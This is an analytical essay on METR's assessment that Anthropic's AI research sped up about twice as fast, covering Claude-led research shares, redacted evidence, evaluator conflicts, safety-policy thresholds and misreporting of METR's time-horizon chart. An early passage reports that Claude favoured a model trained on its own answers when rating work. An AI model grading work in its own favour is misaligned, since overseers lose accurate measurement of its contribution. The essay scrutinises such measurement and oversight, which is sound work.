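In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". It put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Claude "leads" work that Anthropic grades AL4, a level at which people still supervise. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

A model that rates Claude's contribution could be too generous, and Claude did favour the model trained on its own answers in Bansal and Maini's experiment. But a constant rate of false credit could not have produced the rise from February to August. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing, and it was under 1%. False credit can therefore explain the August figure only if its rate grew between the two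 months, perhaps because Anthropic switched to a newer rater or because Claude began writing more of the records that the raters read. People could test this by grading a random sample of work from both months.

A rising share of work led by Claude doesn't necessarily mean faster research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Suppose people lead 100 pieces of work, and Claude adds 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. If every piece counts equally, Claude leads 35 of 135, or 26%, even though the original 100 took as long as before.

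Forecasts from the index depend heavily on the curve chosen. Adding 25 percentage points every six months would take Claude's share to 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two figures would take it to about 92%. The AI blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

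In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached a milestone it had set itself, an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

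Whether OpenAI has reached the first milestone depends on the success rate the milestone requires. In October, its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. If a curve through those rates held for tasks of three working days, the agents would complete about 18% of them on their own. That is a long extrapolation, and an intern who gets clear instructions and some help should do better than an agent working alone on whatever staff assign. Still, OpenAI resolved its own forecast, since it wrote the definition, collected the data and declared the milestone met.

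### From more code to faster research

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models applied to this increase all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

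If coding becomes eight times faster, a ten-hour research job that is half coding takes about 5.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. If AI uses twice as much code as people did for the same work, the real gain in coding is only fourfold and the speed-up falls to 1.6. Researchers could gain more by choosing projects that need a lot of coding. They could also run into new delays. Anthropic has said that human code review is now its constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

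Staff estimates are much larger. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. In METR's own spring survey (METR, 2026), the median answers implied that AI had raised the value of people's work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of three. Even an accurate poll would not measure the company's pace of research, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

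### How METR arrived at 1.9

Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic therefore still did the measuring, while METR fitted and interpreted the trend.

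METR's main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio depends as much on the baseline period as on recent progress. If the earlier rate in the example had been 13.5 points, the same 19 points would give a ratio of 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

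A company's score on an AI index can also start rising twice as fast because the company is catching up with its rivals. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index before its Mythos model and may have just closed the gap. For example, if the industry's best models gain a steady 14 points a year and Anthropic gains 10 a year for 19 months, Anthropic ends up about six points behind. To draw level over the next year, it has to gain about 20 points, twice its old rate, although the industry's pace has not changed. Its growth would then drop back to 14 points a year. METR found that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

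The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 means the past year brought as much progress as 13 months at the old pace, while 2.9 means it brought as much as 35 months. METR's 1.9 is near the middle of that range, so there is no sign that METR picked the most striking estimate.

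METR also made an overall judgment from all its evidence, including nonpublic material. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR listed AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers among the reasons this estimate could be too high, the same problem Naam raised by comparing benchmarks with real work. On the other hand, METR said AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

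### How much of the speed-up METR attributed to AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. If the pace had doubled, removing AI's contribution would leave it about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR was confident that Anthropic's growing use of computing power to train its models could not explain the acceleration, because that growth had not sped up. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

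The cause of a speed-up matters for forecasts because a better model could speed up work on the next one, whereas a burst of hiring gives a more limited boost. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would halt progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

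Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether a finding depended on redacted material. According to thezvi, METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. A table in the published version describes in general terms what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need these details to judge whether the faster pace will last.

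Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that describing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is reasonable, especially for someone who thinks faster progress is dangerous. But a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that merely weakened its case, and readers could not tell the difference. A second evaluator could read the full version and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, without revealing anything to rivals.

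Anthropic also controlled what METR saw, supplying most of what it asked for but withholding some information Anthropic considered too sensitive. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up collected data for METR, did analysis and commented on its work. Their help probably prevented mistakes, but METR learned how to interpret the data partly from the people whose measurements it was checking.

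METR's wider access to Anthropic, which began in October, comes with better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question, and cannot veto findings about risks. Evaluators had to bargain for such terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

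OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the first assessments will focus on alignment and safeguards, so they may leave OpenAI's claim about its research intern unchecked.

### The assessor with a job offer

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people on the project, so one member could have influenced much of the analysis.

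Turning the offer down ended the most obvious interest, but it doesn't show what the person wanted during the talks. Someone hoping to join Anthropic might avoid results the company would dislike, though it isn't clear which results those would have been. The offer would presumably have included shares, which a figure showing fast progress might make more valuable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess, but someone negotiating for shares could want the same results as someone who owns them.

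The review by a colleague is a sensible safeguard, but it works better for errors in calculation than for judgments such as the 80% attributed to AI. METR could have protected those judgments by having team members write down separate estimates before discussing them, then publishing the range without the conflicted member's estimate.

### Investors, regulators and Anthropic's own thresholds

METR published its assessment on 5 November, when Anthropic was planning to list its shares later that month. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the listing could be the largest ever. A company that improves its products twice as fast as before should look more valuable to investors. But a high speed-up figure also gives regulators a reason to step in, and it can bring the company to the limits in its own safety policy.

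Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

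METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later said that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself appeared to have been crossed.

Anthropic has also published speed-up figures in its system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that it issues with new models.

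| Figure | Calculated by | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Anthropic | "Not yet" 2 |
| Indicator in the private risk report | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | Anthropic | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic | About 1.7 |
| AECI, with newer unreleased models | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models | METR | 1.4 |

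The system cards gave lower figures than METR did, but Infobae reports that the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 arose because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Both figures are well inside METR's interval. The wording of the public risk report is harder to explain. METR said it "overall understates" the acceleration, and the understatement kept the company on the safer side of a factor of two. However, the private version of the report called the central estimate more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" could have been an honest reading of the evidence.

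In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its argument that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which presumably made the model look less capable. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and framing, but agreed that the risk was very low.

These cases suggest that Anthropic gives more cautious figures when a high figure would have consequences under its own policy, and more striking figures elsewhere. No policy threshold appears to depend on the share of work that Claude leads or on how much code staff merge. But there are only two cautious cases, and one of them is a single miscounted answer. The figures also measure different things, so Claude could lead 26% of the work while research ran less than twice as fast.

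Anthropic has a political reason as well as a commercial one to publicise rapid AI progress. In June it presented its code figures together with a call for a global mechanism, verifiable by outsiders, to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and rapid progress strengthens his argument. Rules that bound every developer might also hurt Anthropic less than pausing alone.

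Anthropic gave METR the access it needed to contradict the August report shortly before the listing. This is some evidence of openness, though weaker than it would be if investors disliked fast progress. METR also does not seem to have set out to find this result. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

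Anthropic's internal scores will become easier to test when it releases the models behind them. Epoch AI could then run those models on its own index and, if Anthropic publishes the AECI scores it gave METR, compare the two sets of results. Consistently higher scores from Anthropic would suggest that it had tuned its models to its own benchmarks or tested them under more generous conditions. Anthropic has promised a report on the speed of its progress. If it published the score and internal release date of every model in METR's analysis, outsiders could recompute the ratio with a different baseline.

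## The argument over mission and media attention

Much of the argument about the groups that track AI progress concerns their motives. Some critics think people who fear AI gain from alarming curves of AI progress, and that sympathetic experts and readers don't check those curves hard enough. Other critics, who fear AI themselves, complain that the curves mostly help the companies building it.

### Whether alarm pays

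Besides making claims about money, Bass accused one community of "selling the problem, and then selling the solution". He described a feedback loop in which the warnings get louder as the community gets richer, regardless of what AI can actually do.

The first part of this argument describes an ordinary incentive, since any group that measures a danger gets more attention when the danger looks bigger, even when the danger is real. The second part implies that the alarm would keep growing even if AI stopped improving. Nobody can test that yet, because funding and measured progress have risen together, and honest warnings would also have grown stronger over the same period.

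Witkin argues that even experts easily accept flawed research when it makes a widely accepted story look rigorous, a charge that doesn't depend on money. He notes that the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and that Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, described it as "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis similarly thought the chart went viral because people repeat what they want to believe. In the tweets they saw, nobody considered whether a trend in software might not hold elsewhere.

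Wang's remark fits Witkin's theory badly, because if the chart was many people's first introduction to the case, it persuaded people who had not yet accepted the story. The theory fits insiders better. When METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the blogger thezvi replied in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this seemed to be "what has been obviously happening". thezvi also mentioned that Anthropic had redacted key evidence and that the estimates could be wrong, but someone who expected a slower pace would probably have started with the missing evidence.

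### A small world

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risk has almost monopolised the term "AI safety". The circle is small. For example, Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. The magazine quoted both among the autumn's most alarmed voices. Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months, and Cotra said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. They may be right, but their opinions are not fully independent.

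Bak-Coleman, who traced the moves between evaluators, also complains that AEF-1, the evaluators' standard for independence, has "a soft spot for family, friends, and colleagues". Bass calls this small community an "ideological monoculture".

An evaluator's staff can also share an outlook without any pressure from donors or friends, because people who expect slow progress rarely want a job measuring it. If one AI researcher in ten expects very fast progress, and those researchers are ten times as likely as the rest to apply to an evaluator, they would make up just over half of the applicants. They would have held that belief before taking the job, but the staff would still be unrepresentative of AI researchers.

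METR's staff disagree with each other about the future. Kevin Roose of the New York Times asked the group's research leaders how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, would start in 2026. Their answers, reported in a column that The Indian Express republished, ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. That range is wide for a group whose members all think alike, although many people outside the field would consider even 1% alarming.

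Cotra told Roose that METR picks the questions it thinks would be most valuable for the world to know about AI and its risks, "and then the answers are what they are". This is a reasonable defence of the answers, but she also concedes that METR's mission determines its questions. A group worried about AI improving itself has good reason to test software and AI research, which are also areas where developers can train models most effectively. METR's mission could therefore lead it to find a steep curve even if nobody there prefers one.

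When asked about METR's ties to AI companies, a staff member told Mother Jones that it was "extremely important" to minimise any pressure from social or professional connections to them. METR has since changed its conflict policy, and anyone who receives a job offer from the company under assessment, as one member of the Anthropic project did, would now have to withdraw. Rules like this can't do much about an outlook that evaluators and AI companies share.

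### The opposite complaint

Some people who share METR's fears wish it had publicised the chart less. One researcher who wrote a task for METR's suite is now less proud of that work, because investors and developers can use a general measure of capability more readily than the public can. Sequoia Capital's *2026* is an example. In it, the venture capital firm cited METR's data and told company founders in January that the performance of AI agents on long tasks was the one exponential curve to bet on.

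The same researcher compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip companies invested to keep up with that rate because they expected their rivals to, which helped make the forecast come true. AI companies could come to treat a doubling time the same way.

A METR researcher has replied that any prominent measure published during a period of hype will create some hype about itself. The researcher argued that companies already believe in self-improving AI and openly aim for it, while the public doesn't, so the public learns more from publication than the companies do. The researcher also named three signs that would suggest the chart was mainly driving investment: companies asking METR how to make their models more autonomous, business customers choosing products by time horizon, and company roadmaps setting target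 horizons.

The developers' competition over scores is partial evidence that publicity about METR's chart speeds up AI development. Roose wrote that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the chart's upward path, but they would presumably want better models even if METR had never drawn it. The chart can't have caused the original trend, because METR published it in March 2025, after every model in that trend had been released. The faster pace that METR later reported also began before the chart, with models from 2024. Publicity could have added to the pace since the chart was published, but nobody has measured by how much.

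This complaint weakens the claim that METR's mission gives it a simple interest in steep curves. If a steep curve attracts investment to the technology METR worries about, publishing one also hurts that mission. The METR researcher said that more drastic ways to reduce the pressure included releasing numbers less often, doing less publicity or even making a worse benchmark, and that none appealed. METR does avoid colouring the chart's points by company and publishes no leaderboard.

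### How METR handles misreadings

METR's staff regularly correct people who overinterpret their work. In the January note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The author did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

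In March, METR (2026) disclosed that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For Claude Opus 4.5, changes of that size would shrink the gap between the two horizons from about 11-fold to about 3.5-fold. The 50% horizon is the more widely quoted figure, and METR could easily have withheld the finding that it might be lower.

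Some of the strongest testimony to METR's good faith comes from people who dislike how others use its chart. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, believes its staff are doing their "earnest best". Naam rejects the forecasts drawn from the chart but calls the forecasters honest and says many of their predictions have been "stunningly accurate". His testimony carries more weight than a friend's would because accusing them of bad faith would have helped his argument, but it doesn't rule out a blind spot that honest forecasters share.

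METR's own publicity is harder to defend. Witkin calls its launch thread on X an "uncontroversial example of misleading science communication". METR argues that outsiders would write its summaries less carefully, but the summary on its own website described the measure as the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and left out both the 50% success rate and the margins of error.

### What the press and investors left out

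Sequoia extended METR's trend to predict that agents would "work reliably" on tasks that take human experts a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. The word "reliably" has some basis, because Sequoia started from about 30 minutes, which is close to Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Starting from the 50% horizon would have moved the full-day prediction to mid-2026.

The post's other omissions matter more. It gave no margin of error and applied the curve to recruiting, law and medicine, although METR had measured mostly software and research tasks. Going from half an hour to a century of work, about 200,000 hours, takes almost 19 doublings, but METR's original data covered only about ten, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

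Derek Thompson wrote his article in March to correct such misunderstandings, but his opening summary has some of the same gaps. He described the chart as estimating how good models are at "real human tasks" and reported that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours. The summary leaves out that the model would succeed about half the time and that the margin of error was very large. Two weeks before the article, METR had also lowered the figure to about 12 hours.

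In his April column, Roose noted that the tasks covered only programming and AI research, and he mentioned Witkin's critique. But he also wrote that the length of task agents could complete "reliably" was doubling, and described the measure as a way to find out how long agents could work before getting stuck. METR rejects that reading in the first answer of its FAQ. When Newsroom America covered the updated chart in November, it wrote of tasks that models could "successfully complete", again without mentioning the 50% success rate.

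Omitting the 50% success rate changes what a time horizon means in practice. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a user can't assume that trying again will eventually work. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* pointed out that a model with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks could transform the work of a researcher who checks every result, but would be a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

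Leaving out error bars doesn't always make a chart more striking. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's chart for being too short to show the top of Claude Opus 4.6's error bar, which hid how far ahead of the trend the model might be.

Plenty of people gained from the simplified versions. Investors got a reason to invest, developers an advertisement, campaigners a warning and journalists a clear story. METR became famous, though it also took the blame for claims it hadn't made. AI sceptics gained from simplification too. According to Roose, they seized on METR's 2025 trial, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down, as proof that the AI coding boom was mostly hype. However, the trial was small, and METR later estimated that the effect had become a speed-up of about 20%. Any popular result seems to lose its qualifications, so a group's benefiting from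 the loss is only weak evidence that the group caused it.

### From a motive to an error

A motive is not enough to discredit a claim, because that standard would rule out most of this debate. Bass's accusation of alarmism for profit itself drew nearly five million views, according to Protos. The New York Times and the parent company of Mother Jones have both sued OpenAI, as the two publications disclose. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that people who see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to bring unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry. Hanania belongs to the first camp, although an AI start-up, Mechanize, sponsored the post, so his sponsor would probably have misled anyone trying to guess his conclusion.

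A group's motive is still some evidence that its trend may be wrong, but it should count for less once an outsider has checked the trend. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of the trends published by disinterested groups are noticeably too fast, compared with 40% of those from groups that want a striking trend. An outsider recomputes each trend, detecting 80% of the faulty ones but wrongly faulting 10% of the sound ones. If a trend passes, the chance that it is too fast drops to about 5% for a disinterested group and 13% for the others, which narrows the gap between them from 20 percentage points to about eight.

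Outsiders have already checked parts of METR's work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task gets steadily harder for AI each time its human duration doubles. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler reworked the human task times and found that the doubling time was robust. Neither analysis depends on any view of METR's motives, and readers can judge both from the data.

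The parts that outsiders can't redo deserve more suspicion. For METR, these include the choice of private tasks, the estimated human times for the longest ones, the evidence Anthropic redacted, and the staff's own grades in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. It is reasonable to ask for a check before relying on these results, but not to assume they are wrong.

### What should change each side's mind

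A reader of Witkin's article asked him to turn his objections into concrete predictions that METR or a rival group could test. One is already implicit in his argument. METR found that its own engineers were five to 18 times as fast as hired outsiders on tasks from its own code, and Witkin suspects that specialists would speed up long tasks more than short ones. If specialists were twice as fast on a ten-minute task and eight times as fast on a ten-hour one, the gap between the two tasks would shrink from about six doublings to four. A seven-month doubling time measured across that range would become about 10.6 months. If specialists proved faster by the same factor on both, Witkin should accept that his objection affects the level of METR's trend but not its slope.

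More results from the same circle won't reassure people who suspect a shared outlook. They should find it harder to dismiss a time horizon measured by known sceptics who chose their own tasks and timed their own engineers. If the sceptics' doubling time were close to METR's, a shared outlook could hardly explain the trend. If several such teams found much slower growth, METR's defenders would have to take that suspicion seriously, though the difference might still come from the kinds of tasks used.

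Forecasters who rely on METR's chart should look at the companies' records of real work. Naam wants every developer to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises Anthropic for not doing so. If several companies ran successive models on a fixed sample of past assignments, and the horizons grew much more slowly than METR's, forecasters should stop extrapolating METR's trend to that work. There is already one reason for caution, as Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to the one behind METR's estimate for Anthropic.

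After the Anthropic assessment, a sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs better and far more concrete evidence. METR cannot publish what Anthropic redacted, so most of that evidence would have to come from Anthropic.
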